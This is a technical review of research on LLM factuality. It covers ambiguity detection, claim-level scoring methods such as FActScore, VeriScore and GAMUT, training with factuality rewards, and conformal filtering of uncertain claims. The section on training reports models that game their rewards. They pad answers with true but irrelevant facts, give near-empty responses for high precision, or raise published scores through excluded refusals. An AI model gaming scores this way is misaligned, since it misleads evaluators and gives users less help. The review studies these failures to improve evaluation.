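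Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, detect ambiguity without generating answers. A model lists the possible meanings of a question, such as whether "When did *The Office* end?" refers to the American or the British series, then merges equivalent ones. The entropy of the remaining meanings is the ambiguity score. The researchers argue that answers are an unreliable sign of ambiguity. A model that knows only when the American series ended may give that date for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two paraphrases of the same question differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

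Across three datasets, the method's best version had an average AUROC of 0.63 for detecting ambiguity, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers. It also produced 4 to 26 times fewer tokens, a reduction more impressive than its detection performance. The method is designed not to flag clear questions that have several right answers. For example, the question about the fire triangle has one meaning, so its ambiguity score should be zero whether or not the model can name any of the components.

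A low uncertainty score doesn't show that a question is clear, either. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the third version of each question lacks a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking for more information. Missing details tended to lower the uncertainty scores, while several right answers raised them. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that models tend to choose one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer that.

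Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to correct uncertainty scores by adding a prediction of whether the question was ambiguous. For example, when asked how many levels there are in *Pac-Man*, both 256 and 21 can be right, because the difficulty stops increasing after level 21. Their system predicted a 74% chance of error using semantic entropy alone, but almost no chance of error when it also used the ambiguity prediction. On AmbigQA as a whole, the correction raised semantic entropy's score with Qwen3-14B from 0.42 to 0.51.

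It isn't clear that knowledge of ambiguity caused the improvement. On TriviaQA, adding predicted ambiguity raised the score for iterative prompting from 0.20 to 0.57, but adding the dataset's own ambiguity labels, which came from a language model, left it at 0.20. The predictor must therefore have supplied other information about likely errors. The labels mark about 16% of TriviaQA's questions as ambiguous, so even the standard test for questions with one answer includes some with several.

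### Choosing between one answer, a list and "I don't know"

The right response depends on why there are several answers and on what the user needs.

| Situation | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Any right answer will do | One component of the fire triangle | One answer |
| The user wants every answer | All the components | A list |
| The choice depends on facts about the user | A drug for type 2 diabetes | The main options and what the choice depends on |
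| The question has several meanings | The setting of the new *Fallout* game | An answer for each meaning, or a question |
| The model knows no right answer | Kalai's birthday | "I don't know" |

If any right answer will do, it doesn't matter whether the model would choose the same one next time.

A list needs more care because it can mean that every item is right or that only one is. "Heat, fuel and oxygen" makes three claims, all of them true. "Weghorst or van Dijk", in reply to the question about the Dutch goalscorer, means that one of the two is right and the model doesn't know which. If a system presents guesses as a list of options, the question seems to have several right answers when the system just doesn't know the answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3 could have offered its three dates for Kalai as "possible birthdays", and all three would have been wrong.

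A model that can reliably give only some of the right answers should give a partial list. For example, if it is asked for the components of the fire triangle and can reliably name only heat and fuel, it can say that these are two of them. That is true and useful, whereas "the components are heat and fuel" is false because it implies that there are no others. If the model said "I don't know", it would withhold two right answers that it could have given without claiming that the list was complete.

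A system could combine the remedies by first listing the possible meanings of the question. If the meanings lead to different answers, it can answer each one or ask which the user meant. If there is only one meaning, it can sample several answers and have a judge check them. Varied answers suggest that the model knows several right ones if most are adequate, and that it is guessing if most are inadequate. Ilia and Aziz propose using semantic entropy and PROBAR together in this way but leave it to future work. None of these studies tests the whole sequence.

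## Scoring long factual text claim by claim

A biography is harder to check than ten one-word answers about the fire triangle, because it can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the average ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts, and that about 40% of its sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. Researchers therefore split long text into claims, check each one and combine the results into a score. Judging whether a model withheld the right things requires a score of this kind, but the common ones reward either saying very little or guessing.

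### From a response to a score

Suppose a model writes, "Augustin-Jean Fresnel was a German physicist. He designed a lens for lighthouses, and it was a stroke of genius." A typical scoring method has six steps.

1. Split the text into claims: Fresnel was German, Fresnel was a physicist, he designed a lens for lighthouses, the lens was a stroke of genius.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "He" becomes "Augustin-Jean Fresnel".
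3. Drop anything that nobody could check, which here is the stroke of genius.
4. Look for evidence about each remaining claim, in Wikipedia or on the web.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
6. Combine the labels. The evidence supports two of the three claims, so the text has a precision of 0.67.

Min and colleagues developed this approach for biographies. Annotators split each biography into individual facts and checked them against English Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. The team then built an automatic version whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. A model's FActScore is its average precision, meaning the share of its facts that the source supports, over the prompts it answers. On biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. Those systems are now old,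 but most later methods still follow the same procedure.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly fit these assumptions, but other kinds of text don't. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) points out that FActScore also treats every statement as checkable and leaves pronouns in the claims it extracts. One claim from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty begins "His notable film credits", which is useless as a search query.

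SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), extended the approach to other subjects. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague references, and filters out claims that it rates as irrelevant. Song and colleagues found that this filter also discards checkable claims. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EAVer* that the procedure can require 13 calls to a language model or search engine for a single claim.

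Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only checkable claims about events and states, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from GPT-4's short stories, compared with 2.31 from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books. The extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate step.

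Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, the researchers skipped SAFE's relevance step to save time, and that step would have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked. The comparison therefore probably overstates VeriScore's advantage.

### How many claims a good answer needs

Precision takes no account of what a response leaves out. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with a measure of quantity. If a response makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

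precision = S/T,

recall at K = S/K, with a maximum of 1,

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. If S is zero, so is the score. (One formula in the VeriScore paper divides S by the number of claims. That is a slip, since the other formulas only work if S is a count.)

The table compares two responses to the same request.

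| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 at K = 20 | F1 at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At K = 20, response A has full recall and scores 2 × 0.8 × 1/1.8 = 0.89. Response B has a recall of 5/20 = 0.25 and scores 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40. At K = 5, both have full recall, so B scores higher because it has no errors. A moves ahead of B when K rises from 6 to 7.

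K therefore stands for how much the reader wanted, and no ground truth supplies that. Someone writing an obituary might want twenty facts about a person, while someone who has just seen the name in a newspaper might want five. Researchers have to choose a value, and their choices differ:

- *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100, but it also adds an instruction to every prompt to give as many details and examples as possible. A high K is reasonable there because the prompt asks for length.
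- VeriScore uses the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses to that type of prompt. This gave 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations.
- *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. If only half of all claims are supported, this K is about half as large as VeriScore's.

Setting K to a median makes a model's score depend on how much the other models write. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that changing the set of models shifted F1 at K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. The choice of K can have a larger effect. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

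F1 at K also implies a confidence threshold, although the prompt doesn't include it. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current score. At K = 20, response B gains from any further claim that is more than 20% likely to be supported. The threshold would be the same under a rule that deducted only a quarter of a point for each error.

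This makes the score a poor way to evaluate abstention, because it can penalize a model for withholding claims that are as likely to be false as true. Suppose a model is certain of 12 claims and gives eight others a 50% chance each of being true. At K = 20, including all 20 gives an expected score of 2 × 16/40 = 0.80, while leaving out the eight doubtful ones gives 2 × 12/32 = 0.75.

Scoring by precision alone has the opposite fault. An extra claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the response, so the safest strategy is to state only one certain fact.

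### Refusals, hedges and opinions

The scores also differ in how they treat text that isn't a plain statement of fact.

| In the response | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Left out of the average | Scores 0 | Scores 0 |
| A vague claim | Checked like any other | Checked unless the relevance step drops it | Often inconclusive, so unsupported |
| A hedge | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
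| An opinion | Can count as unsupported | Checked unless the relevance step drops it | Skipped |
| A claim with no evidence either way | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Neither treatment of refusals is satisfactory. Leaving them out lets a model improve its score by declining every difficult name. ChatGPT declined 14% of the biographies and InstructGPT 0.5%. Counting refusals as zero would have cut ChatGPT's lead from 16 points to about 8. But F1 at K encourages guessing, as plain accuracy does, because a refusal scores the same as a biography containing forty false claims and no true ones.

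How empty responses are scored can affect results more than which model is tested. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that often answered general requests with a single word, which contained no claims to check. Its average precision was 0.101 when these responses counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

None of the three methods has a label for uncertainty. If the splitter drops "probably" from "She was probably born in 1956", a wrong year counts as much as a confident error, but if it keeps the word, the claim becomes hard to check.

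Admitting ignorance can also lower a score. One PerplexityAI biography included the statement that there is "little information available" about the writer Zamfir Arbore, which Min and colleagues list among the unsupported facts. The label is defensible because they trace the statement to a failed search, and it would have been true only as a report that the search found little information.

Opinions caused more problems for scoring than admissions of not knowing. Five of the 30 unsupported facts that Min and colleagues examined were subjective statements, such as praise that PerplexityAI had copied from a journalist quoted on Wikipedia.

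All three methods count a claim with no evidence either way as an error, whereas the reference-world definition would label it unknown. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. They then merged the last two groups, so a low VeriScore mostly reflects undecided claims, which may or may not be false.

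### Errors in splitting and checking

Splitting text into claims can count the same information several times. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the full statement is true, it earns four points instead of one.

Splitting can also lose information. One response included the claim that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. Song and colleagues therefore keep such claims whole, but long claims are harder to verify because few web pages mention all their parts together.

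Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, say that when a sentence is split into claims, each claim should follow from the sentence, make sense alone, be checkable and be the right size for the checker. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence. On the same texts, FActScore's method produced an average of 22.9 claims and theirs produced 8.1. If a text passes only when every claim does, splitting it into more claims raises the chance that a true text fails. For example, if a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently of each other, an entirely true text has a 78% chance of passing when split into eight claims but 50% when split into 23.

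Even the same method can give different results on the same text. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on a set of responses, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

The choice of evidence has a larger effect. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and changed the ranking. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the precision it reports is probably too low. If some search results support a claim and others contradict it, VeriScore labels the claim inconclusive and counts it as unsupported.

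Two methods from 2026 try to reduce these errors, or at least limit their effects. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences where possible. It lists the people, places, dates and other things a sentence mentions, and links those that the sentence connects. If everything is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, a language model checks the sentence as written. Otherwise, the model checks each link separately and searches again when it can't settle one. Because the model always receives the full sentence, words such as "not" and "probably" aren't lost.

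ElementCheck is no better than VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest. On 2,468 sentences that both covered, its balanced accuracy (average accuracy across labels) was 0.738, compared with 0.744 for VeriScore. When false and undecided sentences were labeled separately, ElementCheck scored 0.571 and VeriScore 0.518, so ElementCheck's advantage is in telling those two apart. It also needed about a third fewer searches.

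The second search accounts for much of ElementCheck's performance. In a version that treated simple and complex sentences alike, adding this search raised the share of unsupported sentences that GPT-4o-mini caught from 16% to 52%. Retrieving twice as many results in a single search didn't help. The links matter less. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used the links, sentence length, number of items or random choice to select the same number of sentences for closer checking. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% with the links and between 65.1% and 65.7% with the other three methods.

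EAVer mainly reduces the number of searches. Zheng and colleagues trained one model to run the whole process. It groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only for groups with a claim it is unsure of, and keeps short notes on what it finds to use when checking later claims. The version built on Qwen3-8B needed 3.1 searches per response, compared with 15.6 for *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster relative of VeriScore, and 107 for SAFE.

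On human-labeled responses, EAVer had a macro-F1 (an average of its performance on supported and unsupported claims) of 74.1, compared with 69.3 for the best other method that used search. But it accepted 36% of the unsupported claims as supported, a high error rate for a fact-checking tool. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.2 without searching, but accepted 42% of the unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues removed abstentions from the test data, so these results don't show how well either system grades an abstention.

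### Padding and misleading combinations

Even with better checking, a model can raise its score with claims that are true but worthless. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text could exceed 80% precision without providing substantial information.

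Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before checking them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, and it favors claims that are surprising given a list of obvious statements, such as "this person exists". The filter also stops a model from scoring points by listing every possibility. If a response says that a coin landed on both heads and tails, splitting that claim produces one true claim and one false one, for a precision of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the response scores zero.

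Core removes informative but off-topic padding only if the grader adds a relevance test. When Amatya and colleagues added such a test to VeriScore, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests for all the models that wrote at length. These drops are upper limits, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the removals.

Claims that are each true can also mislead together. Suppose a response says that lighthouses were lit first by electricity and later by oil. Splitting this into separate claims could produce "lighthouses were lit by electricity" and "lighthouses were lit by oil". Both are true, so the response gets full marks even though it has the order wrong.

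Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, argue against flat lists of facts because an answer can be wrong even when each fact in it is correct. For example, an account of how an everyday object reached its modern form may give the milestones in the wrong order. A flat list also fails when many answers are acceptable. Two people asked which dishes use a certain ingredient may give different lists that are equally good.

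The GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question comes with a description of a complete answer, which serves the same purpose as K in the other scores. The description can include single facts, lists where every item is required, lists where any few items are enough, ordered steps and relationships. Fixed rules turn the description into simple checks. For example, an essential list of seven dishes becomes one essential check for naming at least two, plus a less important check for each dish. A process gets a check for each step and another for their order.

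A language model decides whether the response meets, partly meets, omits or contradicts each check. For checks of equal importance, the score is

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted).

The overall score weights essential checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and background ones at 0.1. A refusal scores zero, which is higher than the score for an answer with too many contradictions. A vague but correct answer, such as the right genus without the species, gets half credit.

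This scoring rewards leaving out doubtful details. Suppose a response meets six of ten equally important checks and omits the other four, for a score of 0.60. If the model guesses at those four and gets two right, the score falls to (8 − 4)/(8 + 4) = 0.33. At 0.60, adding one of the omitted details raises the expected score only if that detail has more than about a 70% chance of being right.

However, the penalty applies only to statements that contradict a check, so naming an eighth dish has no effect, even if the model made it up. GAMUT therefore measures completeness better than hallucination, and someone who cares about both also needs a precision score.

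Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. It omitted 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Every model omitted more checks than it contradicted. Claude Opus 4.8 omitted more than Gemini 2.5 Pro (39% against 31%) but contradicted fewer (2.6% against 5.9%), and scored slightly higher. Some omissions occurred because the model didn't recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.7%.

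The rankings were similar when two other models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. But Gemini also drafted the questions and the descriptions of a complete answer, and changing the judge can't show whether this helped Gemini in the rankings. Human annotators revised the drafts, which reduces the risk of such an advantage.

In GAMUT, 98% of the questions needed something other than single facts, which is the paper's strongest evidence against flat lists. GAMUT sought open-ended questions, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

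### Training models on factuality scores

A score's faults matter more when developers use it to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's responses and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model will learn to pad if padding raises the score.

In early experiments, Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper has the same first author as GAMUT, asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?". It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available and that it could provide more information on immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The model was right to withhold details of his work, but nobody had asked about immigration law.

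They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first part is roughly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the response relevant. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table shows the results of training Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations, averaged over six sets of prompts. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

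| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

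Rewarding precision and detail produced the responses with the highest precision, but they were also the least popular. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added true but less relevant general statements to them. A grader who saw only precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this version over the untrained model, although GPT-4o preferred it only 37% of the time.

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter answers, yet in the table it increased the number of supported claims, probably because of the "+ 1" in the formula. One true claim scores 1/2, while fifty true claims score 50/51, so the precision reward also favors longer answers. Answers did get shorter in an earlier stage of training, which used the most precise of ten sampled responses as the example to imitate. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell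 from 23.5 to 17.5.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that longer responses are less precise mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows reliably. Stopping at that point is sensible abstention rather than gaming the score. But precision also rises when a model leaves out facts it does know, so the score doesn't show whether a short answer reflects good judgement or unhelpfulness.

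Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including Chen and colleagues', but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, almost none of its scores improved significantly. Chen and colleagues' method left precision almost unchanged, at 34% on biographies and 62% on general requests. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The method's reward rose with the number of such claims because its relevance component was too weak to offset them.

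Amatya and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the original result doesn't refute it, because they ran about a tenth of the training and updated only a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the test, though different models did the checking. They had no human evaluation, so some of their gain may come from the model learning what scores well on VeriScore.

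Precision was badly misleading for FAITH, another method in the comparison. Its model answered requests for biographies with a single short sentence that averaged 0.6 claims. Its precision on these was 37%, the highest of any method, but its recall was 2%. A third method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above two thirds. The released model abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and its published score rose because refusals were excluded.

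Other researchers have changed the reward to stop models from exploiting it in particular ways. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, groups repeated claims and gives more weight to claims that are central to the response. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) avoids rewarding copied or empty sentences in answers based on retrieved documents, where checking each statement against its source favours copying. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a reward for general quality and a penalty for length.

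*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) objects that claim-based scores measure what the model included, not what a rich answer should contain. It therefore adds a reward for covering a list of points written for each question. Padding an answer with irrelevant facts then helps less, because they don't match any point on the list. But if a wrong guess is penalized no more than an omission, the model still gains by guessing.

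## Removing, generalising or hedging uncertain claims

A fact-checker can score a biography after a model has written it, but a system that must decide what to leave out while answering often has no source to check against, so it must estimate how likely each claim is to be true. It can then withhold doubtful information by deleting the claim or replacing it with a more general one, or it can keep the claim and add a hedge to warn the reader.

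### Estimating confidence in each claim

Suppose a model has written a biography of the American aviator Amelia Earhart, which gives her birthplace as Atchison, Kansas. A system can estimate the model's confidence in that claim in several ways:

- It can ask the model for a percentage. This is stated confidence.
- It can request the whole biography again several times and measure how many of the new versions support the claim.
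- It can turn the claim into a question, such as "Where was Amelia Earhart born?", have the model answer it several times, and calculate the semantic entropy of the answers (their spread over different meanings). Farquhar and colleagues proposed this version for long texts.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Five models each answered 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split these responses into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia. The team also collected ten extra responses to each request and six answers to each question made from a claim.

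The table gives the range across the five models. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence score and the share of claims that were true.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Calibration error, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with resampled responses | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 |
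| Semantic entropy, one question per claim | 0.59–0.63 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.16–0.23 |

Agreement with resampled responses was the best of the three at separating true claims from false ones. A more elaborate method, which builds a network of claims and responses, improved the AUROC by at most 0.01. Sampling five extra responses worked nearly as well as sampling ten.

If a new biography doesn't mention Earhart's birthplace, that counts against the claim that she was born in Atchison. Counting omissions this way worked better than counting only contradictions for every model on both sets of requests, even though it seems to penalise minor details unfairly. Details that rarely reappear are apparently more likely to be wrong.

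The question method did badly partly because it is hard to write good questions about small claims. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" could also be correctly answered with "comedian" or "writer", so varied answers don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer but reveals it. Bouchard and colleagues note that Farquhar's team got better results with larger claims. The method also needs about 176 further model calls for a response with 25 claims, while ten resampled responses need 11.

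Stated confidence takes the least compute of the three and may be good enough when resampling would take too much. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compared it with other scores that need only one response, using biographies written by the open model gpt-oss-120b. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, and the best score based on word probabilities had 0.69. The probability that the model assigned to "True" when asked whether a claim was true or false had an AUROC of 0.35, worse than guessing. The paper didn't test resampling, so its result doesn't conflict with the table.

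### A draft to edit

Suppose the model's biography reads:

> Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born in Atchison, Kansas, on 24 July 1898. In 1932 she flew alone across the Atlantic in just under 15 hours, landing in County Cork. A farmhand there asked whether she had flown far. She disappeared over the Pacific in 1937.

Two details are wrong. Earhart was actually born in 1897 and landed near Londonderry, at the other end of Ireland. The confidences below are invented, and so are the points for how informative each claim is.

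| Claim | Confidence | Points | More general version | Confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aviator | 99% | 2 | | | |
| Born in Atchison, Kansas | 93% | 3 | | | |
| Born on 24 July 1898 | 60% | 3 | Born in the 1890s | 98% | 1 |
| Flew the Atlantic alone in 1932 | 97% | 3 | | | |
| Took just under 15 hours | 75% | 2 | Took less than a day | 97% | 1 |
| Landed in County Cork | 40% | 3 | Landed on the island of Ireland | 90% | 2 |
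| A farmhand at the landing place asked if she had flown far | 88% | 2 | | | |
| Disappeared over the Pacific in 1937 | 98% | 2 | | | |

With a confidence threshold of 85%, the system has to do something about the birth date, the flight time and the landing place.

### Removing doubtful claims

Deleting those three claims gives:

> Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born in Atchison, Kansas. In 1932 she flew alone across the Atlantic. A farmhand where she landed asked whether she had flown far. She disappeared over the Pacific in 1937.

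Both errors are gone, but so is the flight time, which was right. The farmhand now seems to be standing in the ocean.

Deleting uncertain claims can improve accuracy a lot. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of claims that were true rose from 72% to about 90%. But this also removed more than a third of the true claims.

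Each remaining claim about Earhart is at least 88% likely to be true, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed conformal factuality to solve this problem. It chooses the cut-off from labelled examples:

1. Collect n prompts of the kind that users will send. Have the model answer them, split the responses into claims, score each claim's confidence, and have people label each claim true or false.
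2. For each response, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. This is just above the score of the most confident false claim.
3. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and choose number k, where k = (n + 1) × target, rounded up.
4. In every new response, delete the claims that score below the chosen cut-off.

With 50 examples and a target of 80%, k is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41. The 41st cut-off removes all the false claims from at least 41 of the 50 responses.

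A new response also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the examples, this cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st cut-off is therefore at least 41/51, or 80.4%. This guarantee holds for any method of scoring confidence, but a poor scoring method raises the cut-off, so the system deletes more true claims.

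Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, scoring each claim by how often it reappeared in five new responses. Deleting about half of the claims in biographies raised the share of responses without a false claim from about a quarter to 80%. For questions people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

### What the guarantee doesn't promise

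The guarantee is an average over prompts and over possible sets of labelled examples, not the chance that a particular biography is free of errors. If users asked for biographies of famous and obscure people equally often, a filter could meet an 80% target by making all the biographies of famous people error-free but only 60% of those of obscure people. Someone reading about an obscure person would then be wrong to rely on the 80% figure.

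A particular set of examples can also give a cut-off that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples into 25 for choosing the cut-off and 25 for testing it, the share of error-free responses had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the splits.

The guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of prompt, since a cut-off chosen on biographies may be too low for medical questions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on systems that receive reference documents, and found that the guarantee failed when the prompts changed or the tests included distracting material. A cut-off can still be useful on new prompts. When Bouchard and colleagues moved cut-offs between biographies and science questions, the cut-offs picked out true claims only slightly less well. But a developer who does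 this no longer has a guarantee and should label some of the new responses.

An empty response also counts as a success, because it contains no false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026) found in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this matters a great deal in practice. They studied systems that search for documents up to three times before answering, using the results of each search to choose the next. They took 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split each set in half, using 30 questions to choose the cut-off and 30 to test it.

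Without filtering, the retrieved documents and reference answers fully supported 56% to 76% of responses, depending on the model and dataset. With a 95% target, the figure was 96% to 97%, but 49% to 90% of the responses were empty. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini's results changed when the target rose from 80% to 95%.

| Dataset | Responses with any text left | Fully supported, among those with text |
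|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 65% → 10% | 70% → 72% |
| HotpotQA | 80% → 11% | 77% → 78% |
| TriviaQA | 93% → 48% | 81% → 95% |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the stricter target made the remaining answers hardly any more reliable, and it was met almost entirely by deleting everything. On TriviaQA, the remaining answers became much more reliable.

The small number of examples is part of the problem. With 30 examples and a 95% target, k is 30, so the system uses the highest of the 30 cut-offs. A single confident falsehood can then set the cut-off for every future response. The confidence score may also be poorly suited to the task. It measures how closely a claim resembles the retrieved documents and how closely those documents resemble the question. A sentence with the wrong date can resemble a document almost as closely as one with the right date. Chen and colleagues found that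 small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat larger models' stated confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

In October 2026 the same researchers tested a system in which the model decides whether to search again (Rehman and Yeh, 2026, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*). With the newer GPT-6 Luna, the filter still left 83% of the Natural Questions responses empty at the 95% target. It did improve the remaining answers here, of which 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% without filtering.

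Removing every claim from a response amounts to abstaining completely, and the user should at least see "I don't know". If this is the usual outcome, it is simpler to decide whether to give or withhold the whole response, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* does with similar statistics. Anyone reporting a conformal target should also report how many responses still have text after removal, how often that text is fully supported, and whether it still answers the question.

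### When deletion damages the text

Deleting claims can mislead a user even when every remaining claim is true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people with that name, including a blues guitarist and a politician, and said it needed more information to identify the right one. Filtering reduced this to a short biography of the guitarist. This removed the response's most useful expression of doubt, so a user who wanted the politician would no longer learn that the name was ambiguous.

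One remedy is to treat claims that depend on each other as a group. If the system removes the landing place, it should also remove the farmhand's question or rewrite it to make sense without the place. Another remedy is to choose among complete responses. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards whole responses with high total confidence instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports that this produces more useful output than deletion does, especially when claims depend heavily on one another.

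Filtered text also looks more certain than the model was. Bouchard and colleagues warn that this could lead readers to trust the errors that remain. Their software therefore keeps the original response and lists each claim with its confidence and whether the filter removed it.

### Making claims more general

A question can have correct answers at several levels of detail, or granularity. For example, "24 July 1897", "1897" and "the 1890s" are all correct answers to when Earhart was born. Goren and colleagues credit Yona and colleagues with showing that standard tests accept only one level, and so penalise correct but less specific answers.

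Goren and colleagues use these levels in a method called Selective Abstraction ("abstraction" here means making a claim more general, and has nothing to do with abstention). The same model carries out every step:

1. It writes a response.
2. It splits the response into claims.
3. It states its confidence in each claim, with the full list in view.
4. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each.
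5. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold.
6. The model combines the chosen versions into a new text.

For Earhart's birth date, the series might be 24 July 1898 (60%), July 1898 (61%), 1898 (65%) and the 1890s (98%). At a threshold of 85%, the system chooses the 1890s. The full result is:

> Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born in Atchison, Kansas, in the 1890s. In 1932 she flew alone across the Atlantic in less than a day, landing on the island of Ireland. A farmhand there asked whether she had flown far. She disappeared over the Pacific in 1937.

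Everything in this version is true, and the farmhand is back on land.

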